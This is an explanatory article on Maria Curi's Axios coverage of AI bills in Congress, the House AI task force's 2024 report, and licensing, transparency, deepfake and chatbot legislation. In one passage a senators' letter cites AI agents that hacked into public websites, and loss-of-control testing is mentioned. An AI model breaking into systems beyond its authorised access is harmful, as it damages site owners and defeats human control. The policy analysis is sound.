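# Maria Curi's Axios reporting on AI bills in Congress and the House AI task force

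## Maria Curi's job at Axios and how she reports on Congress

Maria Curi is a technology policy reporter at Axios, a news company in Arlington, Virginia, that publishes short articles and email newsletters. She has worked there since 2023. Much of her reporting covers attempts in the US Congress to write laws on artificial intelligence. It tends to focus on the period before a vote, when staff are circulating drafts and lobbyists are making calls. Little of this activity leaves a public record, so the value of her reporting depends heavily on who her sources are, what they tell her and their reasons for talking.

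### Career and newsletters

Curi studied journalism at the University of Iowa. According to Roush (2023), in *Axios hires Curi to cover tech policy*, she interned at Politico and two public-interest newsrooms, then covered trade for Inside U.S. Trade, a subscription news service. In 2021 she joined Bloomberg Law, where she wrote about cybersecurity and telecommunications, and by February 2022 she had moved to the technology beat at Bloomberg Government (Roush, *Curi now covering tech for Bloomberg Government*, 2022). These trade publications serve subscribers who follow rules and bills for work and want to hear about changes before they are official.

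Axios hired Curi for the same kind of job in February 2023, to help launch a technology policy newsletter within Axios Pro, its first paid subscription service. Axios Pro had started a year earlier with newsletters on corporate deals, each costing $599 a year (Turvill and Kersley, *Axios launches $599-a-year Pro newsletters*, 2022). A health care policy edition followed in November 2022, and the technology policy edition, which Curi wrote with Ashley Gold, launched on March 27, 2023 (Axios, 2023). The paid policy service lasted through the Congress in which the House set up its AI task force. It ended in August 2025, when Axios emailed subscribers that its policy reporters would write for its free newsletters instead. Darcy, who obtained the email, saw the change as a setback for the company's attempt to charge for inside information from Washington (*Axios’ Quiet Retreat*, 2025).

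Less than six weeks later, on September 12, 2025, Gold and Curi began AI+ Government, a free Friday newsletter. In the first edition, Gold and Curi (2025) said they would cover how governments regulate, buy and use AI, and they listed the contest between state and federal rules among their main topics. Gold left for Semafor, another news company, in the summer of 2026. In the last edition, on September 25, 2026, Axios (2026) told readers to look for its AI policy news in AI+, the company's weekday AI newsletter. In November 2026, Axios named Curi as one of the three writers of AI+, with Ina Fried and Madison Mills.

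Her coverage has widened. On her author page, Axios describes her beat as regulators and the technology industry, in the US and abroad. The June 2026 stories listed there include one on Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for an AI tax and several on a dispute between the White House and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Axios also holds company-sponsored events where its reporters interview lawmakers. Anthropic sponsored the one on March 24, 2026, which Axios disclosed in its account of the event, *The U.S. Constitution should protect state-level AI regulation, Rep. Ross says*. Curi interviewed Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat who defended states' right to regulate AI, and Gold interviewed the chief technology officer of the District of Columbia. Anthropic's head of economics spoke in a separate segment that Axios labeled as the sponsor's. Axios's publisher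 led that segment instead of the reporters. There is no evidence that the sponsorship affected either reporter's coverage.

### The path of a bill

Before introducing a bill, a member of the House or Senate often publishes a discussion draft for comment. Once introduced, the bill goes to the committee that handles its subject, and most bills stop there. If the chair takes one up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House and Senate must both pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it.

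The annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act or NDAA, went through all of this in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) gives the dates. The House bill began in June as a narrower measure on how the military buys equipment. At a markup on July 15, the House Armed Services Committee expanded it into the full defense bill and approved it 55 to 2. The House passed it 231 to 196 on September 10. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own version, mostly behind closed doors, which the Senate passed 77 to 20 on October 9. The leaders of the two committees then negotiated a single text without a formal conference committee and released it on December 8. The House agreed to it on December 10 and the Senate on December 17, and President Trump signed it on December 18.

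Between October 9 and December 8, a small group decided which provisions would survive, without public votes on each one. Outsiders who wanted to know how a provision was faring had to ask someone in the group or someone lobbying it. Two of the Axios stories described below date from those weeks.

Sponsors put up with this because the NDAA is a must-pass bill, one that Congress has to enact. CSET, a research center that tracks AI laws, says the bill has this label because it has strong support in both parties and because it sets policy and authorizes budgets for the Defense Department. Congress does finish it, though often late, at an average of 45 days into the fiscal year since fiscal 1977. A small AI bill on its own has to compete for floor time, and in the Senate a determined minority can block it. Once it is part of the defense bill, opponents can vote against it only by voting against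 the whole defense bill. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had taken this route, and CSET counted 37 sections related to AI in the law signed in December 2025. The drawback for sponsors is that negotiators can quietly drop a measure as well as add one.

Almost everything Curi has written about Congress since 2025 uses the term preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress passed a single rule on what chatbots must disclose and preempted state laws on the subject, a stricter California rule could no longer be enforced. Congress has wide power to do this, though the Constitution also protects the states. Hung (2026) examines this tension through the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate struck from a budget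 bill in July 2025. Hung focuses on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government.

### Format and sources

An Axios item is short and divided into labeled paragraphs. "Why it matters" gives the stakes in a sentence or two, "Driving the news" reports the latest event, "What they're saying" contains quotations, and "Reality check" covers obstacles and doubts. The November 21, 2025 edition of AI+ Government had five items in 1,632 words, which Axios (2025) estimated would take six minutes to read. This format suits readers who already know the bill, but it leaves out the legislative history and most of the bill's text, which other readers would need.

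The labels do not separate what a source said from what the reporters think. The lead item that day was about House Republican leaders' work on a new proposal to preempt state AI laws. Two Republican aides had told Curi and Gold about it the night before. Under "Reality check", the reporters gave their own assessment that the effort was "a long shot", because the leaders of both armed services committees were wary of putting preemption in the defense bill and some conservative governors objected to it along with the Democrats. A reader in November could judge the assessment only by those reasons, but it was right. Two weeks later lawmakers had rejected the idea, as Axios reported in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

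Congressional aides are important sources for Curi because they write the bills and sit in the negotiations. In July 2023, Axios published her guide to the Republican staff working on AI legislation, which listed them by name and office (Axios, 2023). Aides who speak to her about talks in progress are usually not named, so she can weigh their access but readers cannot. Two aides who agree are better evidence than one, though they may have learned the same fact in the same briefing. A report based on unnamed aides can establish how people with some access described events on a certain day. Confirming that the description was accurate requires later evidence, such as a published text, a recorded vote or reporting by a second outlet with its own sources.

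A document is firmer evidence because its wording is fixed and others can compare it with what comes out later, but it still needs care. In March 2023 Gold quoted a memo that Axios (2023) had obtained on why bills to restrain large technology companies were in trouble. The Republican staff of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee wrote it. According to the memo, several Republican senators had declined to back one of the bills again. This proved only what the staff were telling people. Axios asked all six Republicans who had backed the bill in the previous Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley's spokesperson said he still supported it, and the rest declined to comment.

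A draft bill may be one of several. The day before the November 2025 newsletter, sources told Axios that multiple preemption drafts were circulating in Washington, one modeled on a California law, and that all of them were still changing. A reporter who had any one of them would have had a real draft, but it might already have been dropped.

The word "obtained" also doesn't identify who provided the document. A sponsor who gives a reporter an early copy of a bill gets coverage on a chosen day, and the first story will rely on the sponsor's explanation. An opponent may leak the text to raise the alarm while there is still time to change it. A lobbyist can use it to show clients that he is well connected. The reporter gets a story that her competitors don't have, which gives her a reason to keep all of these people willing to call again.

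When an organization shares an announcement with Axios first, readers know the source. The last edition of AI+ Government opened with a letter, "shared exclusively with Maria", from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Khanna's proposals included a binding AI treaty with China and a global pause on AI systems that improve themselves. Axios described him in the first sentence as a potential presidential contender for 2028. The item is good evidence of what Khanna proposed, but it quotes no reply from Rubio and no critic of the plan, so it is little help in judging the plan's chances. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology executives and investors, used the same edition to announce which Democrats it would support. In that item, Axios added that more than 170 Democratic organizers and campaign staff had asked their party to refuse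 the group's money.

Curi has sometimes pointed out what a source stands to gain from an exclusive. In the March 2023 preview edition that carried Gold's story, she had an exclusive on an internet access survey by Amdocs, which sells software to telecommunications firms. Nearly half of the 1,000 respondents held the federal government responsible for fair access, while only 18% held the companies responsible. Curi wrote that the results were "clearly helpful" to the industry and gave the survey's date, sample and margin of error, so readers could evaluate it.

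### The GAIN AI Act, November 2025

On November 19, 2025, Axios reported in *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* that White House officials were pressing lawmakers to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill. Two days later, the newsletter credited the story to Curi, saying four sources familiar with the matter had "told Maria".

The bill, by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chip companies fill orders from American customers before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate had passed it in its version of the NDAA, as part of a package of amendments considered noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version did not contain it, so negotiators had to decide whether to include it in the final NDAA. Microsoft and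 Amazon, which buy many of these chips, supported the bill, while Nvidia, which makes them and wanted to sell them in China, opposed it.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also opposed the bill. The law firm Akin Gump had already reported in September, in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), that he was urging Senate Republicans to drop it. Curi added that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles the president's dealings with Congress, had joined him, and that officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Axios wrote that this made the bill's chances of inclusion "slim to none", without attributing the forecast to a source. Banks and the White House did not respond to requests for comment.

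The story didn't identify its four sources by name, employer or position on the bill. Supporters could have talked to rouse their allies, and opponents could have talked to make the bill look doomed, which helps defeat it in a negotiation. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) supported the core of the story, citing people familiar with the matter. Some of these people may also have been Axios's sources, which weakens the corroboration, but a second newsroom had at least found the account credible enough to publish.

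The forecast was correct. In early December, two sources told Nextgov/FCW that the measure would be left out (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025), and MeriTalk reported that it was missing from the negotiated text when that appeared. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and the Senate then passed that text without changes, so nobody can have put the bill back in before Trump signed. The GAIN AI Act is also absent from the short titles listed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* entry. That absence is weak evidence by itself, because the list omits the COINS Act too, a set of limits on American investment in Chinese technology that Kraus describes as part of the same law.

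It is harder to say whether the phone calls decided the matter. TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story from December 3, gave much of the credit to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the Capitol that day. The House had also never adopted the provision. Curi had correctly reported that the White House was applying pressure and that the bill would probably fail, but the link between the two remains only a reasonable inference.

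In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks's office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Senate's next defense bill would include another of his measures, which would write Trump's existing restrictions on exports of the most advanced AI chips into law.

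## The House AI task force and its December 2024 report

The House AI task force had 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who spent most of 2024 working out what Congress should do about AI. Axios covered it from a few days before its launch until its members were asking for a successor. Much of the coverage relied on its chair, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Unlike the unnamed sources in the GAIN AI Act story, he spoke on the record, so readers can compare what he promised with what the group produced.

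### The promise of legislation

On February 15, 2024, Axios reported that House leaders would announce an AI working group within days, with Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Obernolte said the group would write a regulatory framework covering subjects from the workforce to copyright, and would work with the Senate on a version that both chambers could pass. "We will create legislation, we will introduce it," he said, but he warned that this would be "the work of years and years". Darrell Issa, another California Republican who was joining, had the more modest aim of pulling together what the committees were already learning. Lieu's office did not respond to Axios.

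The launch on February 20 confirmed the story's account of the group's leaders and size, but legislation was no longer part of the plan. Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced that the task force would seek to produce a report with principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". The news outlet GZERO Media reported in *House launches bipartisan AI task force* that the group would not write legislation. In his own statement that day, Obernolte promised only a report.

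A task force like this cannot hold a markup. Its members can introduce bills under their own names, but those bills go to the standing committees like any others. The announcement also committed the group to consulting the "committees of jurisdiction", the ones that already handled each subject. If the group had drafted its own framework, it would have competed with those committees, which may be why the leaders gave it a smaller job than Obernolte had described.

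Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each chose 12 members. They ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive New York Democrat, to Michael Cloud, a conservative Texas Republican, and together they sat on 20 House committees. Obernolte was the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), the Republican-leaning policy group's account of an event it hosted. The task force met 25 times in 2024 and heard from more than 100 experts.

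### What the task force recommended

The task force published its report on December 17, 2024. The report has 273 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters on subjects including national security and farming. The group gave Axios the report first. Axios's story that day quoted Johnson, Obernolte and Lieu but no critics, though it noted that the report mostly contained broad principles instead of detailed policy.

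The report sets out seven principles. The task force members wanted Congress to ask whether an AI problem is new or already covered by existing law, match rules to risks, keep people at the center of policy, and legislate in steps as the technology changes.

The task force's main structural choice was to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry. At the Ripon Society event, Obernolte argued that the same software might be unacceptably risky in a medical device but harmless in a video game, and that the agency that regulates medical devices knows the difference. He thought the European Union had taken the wrong approach with its AI Act, a single law that applies across industries.

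Ami Bera, a California Democrat and doctor who served on the task force, said at the same event that AI systems change, so the product an agency approves this year could be "totally different a year from now". He also wondered whether an algorithm a hospital had tested on patients in San Francisco would work in rural Alabama. A general-purpose model is even harder to fit into this scheme, because it belongs to no industry until someone puts it to use. A banking regulator can check how a bank uses the model, but it has no obvious authority over how the developer built it.

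The approach also depends on agencies having enough money and staff. At the report's press conference, Obernolte said that many departments already had the resources they needed. Axios reported alongside his remark that Congress was preparing a stopgap budget that would keep important technology agencies underfunded into 2025.

The task force recommended privacy laws that apply generally and do not single out a technology, along with access to data in ways that protect privacy. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and neither recommendation specifies what such a law would require of companies. The civil rights chapter is more concrete. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) lists the chapter's five recommendations, which include keeping a human involved in significant decisions, telling people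 when AI affects them and giving regulators the expertise to find discrimination.

The task force was cautious about restricting open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Publishing weights helps researchers and small companies, but also criminals and foreign rivals. Kudrin and colleagues interpret the chapter to mean that the members did not find restrictions justified in 2024 but left open the possibility of supporting them later.

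The members described several ways to preempt state laws, including a ban on state action for a set period, and recommended a study. Obernolte soon went further, and by May 2025 he had been "instrumental" in drafting House Republicans' moratorium on state AI laws, according to the committee chairman cited in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025).

### The test of "clear, demonstrable risk"

The task force members wrote that Congress should not impose "undue burdens" on AI developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. A law against using AI to make sexual images of children would meet it, because people already do this. So would a rule requiring human review of automated decisions in a field with documented discrimination. A licensing system, under which developers need government approval before they release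 certain models, would not meet it if its supporters could point only to what future models might do.

Congress could read "undue" as allowing light burdens, such as reporting a test result to an agency, even when the risk is uncertain. A risk can also be demonstrable before it has hurt anyone. If testers showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, Congress could act without waiting for an attack. But elsewhere the members wrote of demonstrable harms, a stricter standard that could mean waiting until the damage is done.

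The test also has a practical weakness because developers hold much of the evidence about their newest models. If Congress considers it an undue burden to make them share that evidence, it may never see the proof needed to meet the test. The task force recommended more research on how to evaluate AI systems, which would help outsiders produce their own evidence, but only about models they can examine.

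Groups that often disagree supported the idea. Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, collected comments from advocates and researchers in the three days after the task force published its report. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, praised the members for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, which wanted stronger civil rights rules, also approved of the focus on real harms in areas such as deepfakes, where a broad law could restrict speech. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that acting only after harm occurs would let preventable harms persist, citing social media as the precedent.

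### The bills that the task force left out

The report endorses few specific bills. Axios reported that disagreements over wording had made naming bills counterproductive. Members generally agreed, for example, that AI bias was a problem but differed on how to reduce it. Axios added that with Republicans taking control in January, there was little incentive to finish any AI bill in 2024.

The story listed four bills that already contained ways of carrying out the report's ideas:

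- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, by Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat on the task force, would require companies to assess their systems for bias and report the results to the Federal Trade Commission.
- The AI Grand Challenges Act, by Obernolte and Lieu, would reward researchers and entrepreneurs for solving problems in fields such as health and national security.
- The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, by Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, with Obernolte, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keep its databases up to date with AI.
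- The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would order a government study of AI's environmental effects and set up a voluntary system for companies to report theirs.

Only Clarke's bill would impose a substantial duty on companies, and the report may have omitted it because of the dispute over bias. But the report also omitted the task force leaders' own bill on research prizes, which that dispute can't explain. Perhaps endorsing one bill would have forced the group to argue about all the others.

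Axios's explanation needs some qualification. In its story on the report's release, Axios noted that the task force did name the CREATE AI Act, a bill on computing for researchers. But the members did not ask Congress to build the full program. They wrote that the existing pilot "should be monitored in preparation for a possible full-scale" version.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, gave a different account in May 2025. According to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs*, he said that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific proposals. Nextgov described the report itself as endorsing more than a dozen bills. Beyer's account carries weight because he served on the task force, but the article identifies only the CREATE AI Act. The members may have agreed on a list among themselves and kept most of it out of the published text, which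 would reconcile the two accounts, but neither outlet reported this.

By either account, the task force fell short of what Obernolte had promised in February. It produced no framework bill and no joint text with the Senate, where a separate bipartisan group had published its own roadmap in May 2024. Critics had faulted that roadmap too for lacking specific legislative proposals. Axios had correctly reported the incoming chair's plans, but he didn't have the power to carry them out alone.

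### Reactions to the report

Some critics thought the report was too weak. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Iyer and Hendrix that the report described many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" to address them. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty was disappointed that the members had moved competition policy to an appendix and were content to let the courts decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

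Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the principles but thought the task force "completely punts" on state laws. He predicted that states would pass so many AI rules in 2025 that the rest of the report could become irrelevant. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, found the report clear about what to regulate and who should do it. His description fits the chapters on particular industries better than those on privacy or copyright.

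Obernolte had already answered the charge of vagueness at the press conference, saying, "We think we've got some runway to be able to work through those issues." Lieu called the report "only the first step" and said that, with AI changing so fast, the members knew that "we don't know what we don't know". That is a reasonable argument against writing detailed rules too early, but a less persuasive defense of delay, because a Congress that doesn't know how fast AI will change can't know how much time it has either. By April 2026, Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) was reporting that states had stepped in where Congress had not acted.

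### The push for a select committee

The task force's work ended with the report. In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios that he was pushing to replace the task force with a select committee on AI, a committee the House creates for one subject. He was meeting resistance from the existing policy committees, which he said felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away". He denied any such intention, saying that bills could still go to two or three of those committees but someone had to get them started.

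Jurisdiction over a subject lets a committee's chair control which bills move forward and brings the chair attention from every company and interest group the bills affect, so chairs have strong reasons to protect it. AI touches almost every committee's jurisdiction, and Obernolte said at the Ripon Society event that the number of committees involved had surprised him. In December 2024, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, said that disputes over jurisdiction had helped block his proposal for visas for foreign science students despite "overwhelming bipartisan support".

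Obernolte told FedScoop that he would settle for a working group or another task force (*California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*). Bera said members of both parties had hoped that House leaders would turn the task force into a select subcommittee. In May 2025, Beyer said that Republicans and Democrats were still encouraging Johnson to create a follow-up group. House Democrats then set up their own commission, with Ted Lieu as one of its three leaders, and Jeffries planned to hold his first meeting with it in January 2026, according to *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), from Lieu's office. In late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still arguing for a select committee, this time a joint one with the Senate, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

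### What became of the recommendations

The federal law that most clearly matches the task force's recommendations is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The task force had urged Congress to act against deepfakes, but its report can't have prompted the bill, which senators had introduced six months earlier.

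Most of the other recommendations that have advanced have only reached the bill stage. On April 27, 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier bipartisan proposals. *REPS LIEU AND OBERNOLTE INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL TO ADVANCE AMERICAN LEADERSHIP* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a way to act on many of the task force's recommendations. It includes voluntary technical standards, whistleblower protections and a research prize much like the one in the AI Grand Challenges Act. "It is not designed to be controversial," Lieu told CNBC, in a story his office reposted as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The bill leaves out preemption and mandatory testing. Obernolte reserved preemption for a separate draft, the Great American AI Act.

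The bill left out the hardest questions, but jurisdiction remained a problem. The official record in govinfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to seven committees, from Agriculture to Ways and Means, each responsible for its own part. It was still pending in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

Smaller bills that fit within one committee have done better. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved several, including the CREATE AI Act by a vote of 29 to 0. The act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program since 2024 that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Without it, Obernolte said in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".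 An earlier version cleared committees in both chambers in the previous Congress but went no further, which Obernolte blamed on fears about the cost to taxpayers. He told FedScoop that companies would donate most of the computing power. He and Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025.

At the same markup, Ross's bill returned as the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. According to the House Science Committee's summary, it directs NIST to run a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems. Another bill, which passed 34 to 1, would improve how the government measures the energy and water that data centers use, a subject close to that of Markey's bill. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had wanted it to cover data centers' effects on nearby communities. She didn't offer her amendment because, she said, the Republican majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she did.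 The June bills contain nothing like Clarke's requirement that companies report on bias.

The task force also recommended that customers who benefit from new power infrastructure bear most of its cost. On September 16, 2026, the House passed a bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs. Axios' *House votes to curb AI data center costs* (Santaliz, 2026) described the bill as a response to a contentious issue before the midterm elections, and CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* pointed to growing pressure on lawmakers over the data center boom. That pressure probably contributed more to the vote than the task force's 2024 recommendation.

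## Bills on licensing, transparency, deepfakes and child safety

The AI bills that Axios followed differ widely in what they would require of companies. Some would bar developers from releasing a powerful model until they had dealt with a government agency, while others would offer voluntary standards. A third group addresses specific harms, mainly sexual deepfakes and chatbots that children confide in. These narrower bills have advanced further, and one is now law.

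### Approval before release

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee hearing that he supported regulation and a new agency for AI, as Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) recounted. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. A month later, Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* described a document setting out Hawley's five principles for a law. One would require a license to create a generative AI model, the kind that produces text or images. Another would let people sue companies over harm from AI. By September, he and Blumenthal had a joint framework, an outline without bill text, that kept the licensing idea and, according to Axios' *Bennet pitches his AI agency* (2023), included a new agency.

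The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the two senators introduced on September 29, 2025, requires less. Its sponsors gave Axios the announcement first. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy advanced AI until they complied with a new testing program in the Energy Department. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), does not require a model to pass a test, though Axios' description could easily suggest that it does. A developer must "participate in the program" and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights when the energy secretary asks for them. It may then release the model whatever the testers find. A developer that refuses faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

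The bill covers systems whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the secretary can change that definition only if Congress enacts a resolution approving the change. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, but using the model inside the company does not. The department would run classified tests for dangers such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries. It would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

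In effect, the senators postponed the license until the government had collected evidence for it. This fits the House task force's standard of "clear, demonstrable risk" better than the senators' 2023 framework did, because the tests would give Congress information that developers now hold. But the bill does not define participation, and the department only has to "offer" testing, so a company that supplied its documents but declined a particular test could argue that it had complied. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, described a duty to submit information before deployment, which is stricter than a duty to answer requests.

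For now, members of Congress depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them, sometimes in private. On March 18, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark privately briefed members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. Curi first reported the briefing, citing sources familiar with the meeting. The March 20 edition of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) summarized her report, adding that the briefing touched only briefly on the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Without a public transcript, outsiders can't check that account or learn what Clark told the members about Anthropic's models.

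In a September 2026 letter first obtained by Axios, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its election recess. President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

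That month, two Democratic senators, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, announced the AI Regulator Act. Bennet had been proposing an agency for digital platforms since 2022, and the 2023 version, with Welch, explicitly addressed AI. The last edition of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) said in a single sentence that the new bill would create a federal regulator that could certify advanced models before release and pause some releases for up to six months. A temporary pause is a weaker power than refusing a license, which can keep a model off the market indefinitely. Axios did not explain whether the regulator could still refuse certification after six months, so it is unclear how much weaker. The bill had little chance in the Congress that ends in January 2027 because both sponsors were Democrats and Republicans held majorities in both chambers.

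### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of licensing want the government to check models before release, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. *Check Before Launch*, by the center-left think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting. In one version of the plan, the Commerce Department's office for AI testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would decide which models are safe enough to release. Third Way considers this straightforward because another Commerce bureau already controls exports of advanced chips. But chip exports are easier to judge because a chip's specifications are known. CAISI would have to find out what a model can do, and an unsafe model that passed weak tests would reach the public with the government's approval.

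Critics also doubt that one agency could know enough. The Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023) argued for regulating AI industry by industry, as the House task force later did. It added that the United States had never made internet companies get a license before selling their services. The argument is persuasive against a license for every AI product. It is weaker against a license that covers only the most capable models and only dangers that no industry regulator handles, such as help with building a biological weapon.

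The White House and Johnson mainly object that rules would slow innovation. Developers replace their models often, so a six-month pause could use up much of the time when a new model earns money, and a foreign competitor might not have to wait. Supporters can reply that most models would pass quickly, but the speed of testing depends on how many skilled testers the agency can hire.

Licensing can also favor large firms. Lawyers, security staff and test reports cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take up a larger share of its budget. This is a reason for some caution about Altman's support for a new agency, since OpenAI can afford to comply more easily than a new competitor can. A high computing threshold would exempt most small companies, because very few can pay for such a large training run. But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill weakens this exemption by counting anyone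 who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A start-up that adapted a very large open model could therefore face the same duties and minimum fine as the company that trained it.

### Voluntary standards

In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would authorize CAISI to work with companies on voluntary standards, benchmarks and guidelines for transparency. It would also fund prize competitions, open more federal data to the public and set up test facilities with the national laboratories. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* was based on a release the sponsors shared with Axios first, and quoted only them.

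Suppose CAISI published a benchmark for how much a model helps someone break into a computer network. A company could advertise a good result, hide a bad one, or never run the test. A disclosure requirement would stop it from hiding a bad result, but Congress would also have to require the test itself. Without a shared benchmark, each company could disclose only tests on which its model does well, and customers couldn't compare the scores. The Young-Cantwell bill would therefore supply benchmarks that a mandatory law would need, even though it would not force anyone to publish anything.

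The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024, with broad industry support, and the sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. It was left out after a few Republicans objected, including Ted Cruz of Texas, who now chairs the committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released principles for a wider AI law in October 2026, including a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). By then, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

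### Deepfakes

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe. Cruz sponsored it in the Senate and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, in the House. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that requirement.

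If a student used an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posted it on a social network, prosecutors could charge the student. The social network would have two days to remove the picture after the classmate reported it. The company that built the generator would have no new duty unless it also ran the social network.

This probably helped the bill pass. AI developers had little reason to fight it, and hardly anyone defends the conduct it punishes. Congress did not have to predict what future models might do, create an agency or settle the dispute over preemption. Melania Trump also campaigned for it. By contrast, the NO FAKES Act would protect everyone's voice and likeness from unauthorized copies, which raises harder questions about parody, films and news. In June 2026, Steptoe still listed it as introduced.

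Even a narrow bill can stall. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or distribute them, passed the Senate in January 2026, but Steptoe listed no House vote by June.

The removal rule can lead platforms to take down lawful speech. They have 48 hours to act and face a penalty only for leaving an image up, so they have a reason to delete it without checking whether the complaint is genuine.

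### Two bills on children and chatbots

On September 16, 2025, parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee how their children had harmed themselves after talking to AI chatbots. Hawley said that talking with such parents and seeing the chat records they showed him had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*. Within weeks he was circulating a draft of the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Axios reported this in *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*, based on a document it had obtained. A source familiar with the matter told Axios the thinking was that bills focused on harm to children could "go the distance".

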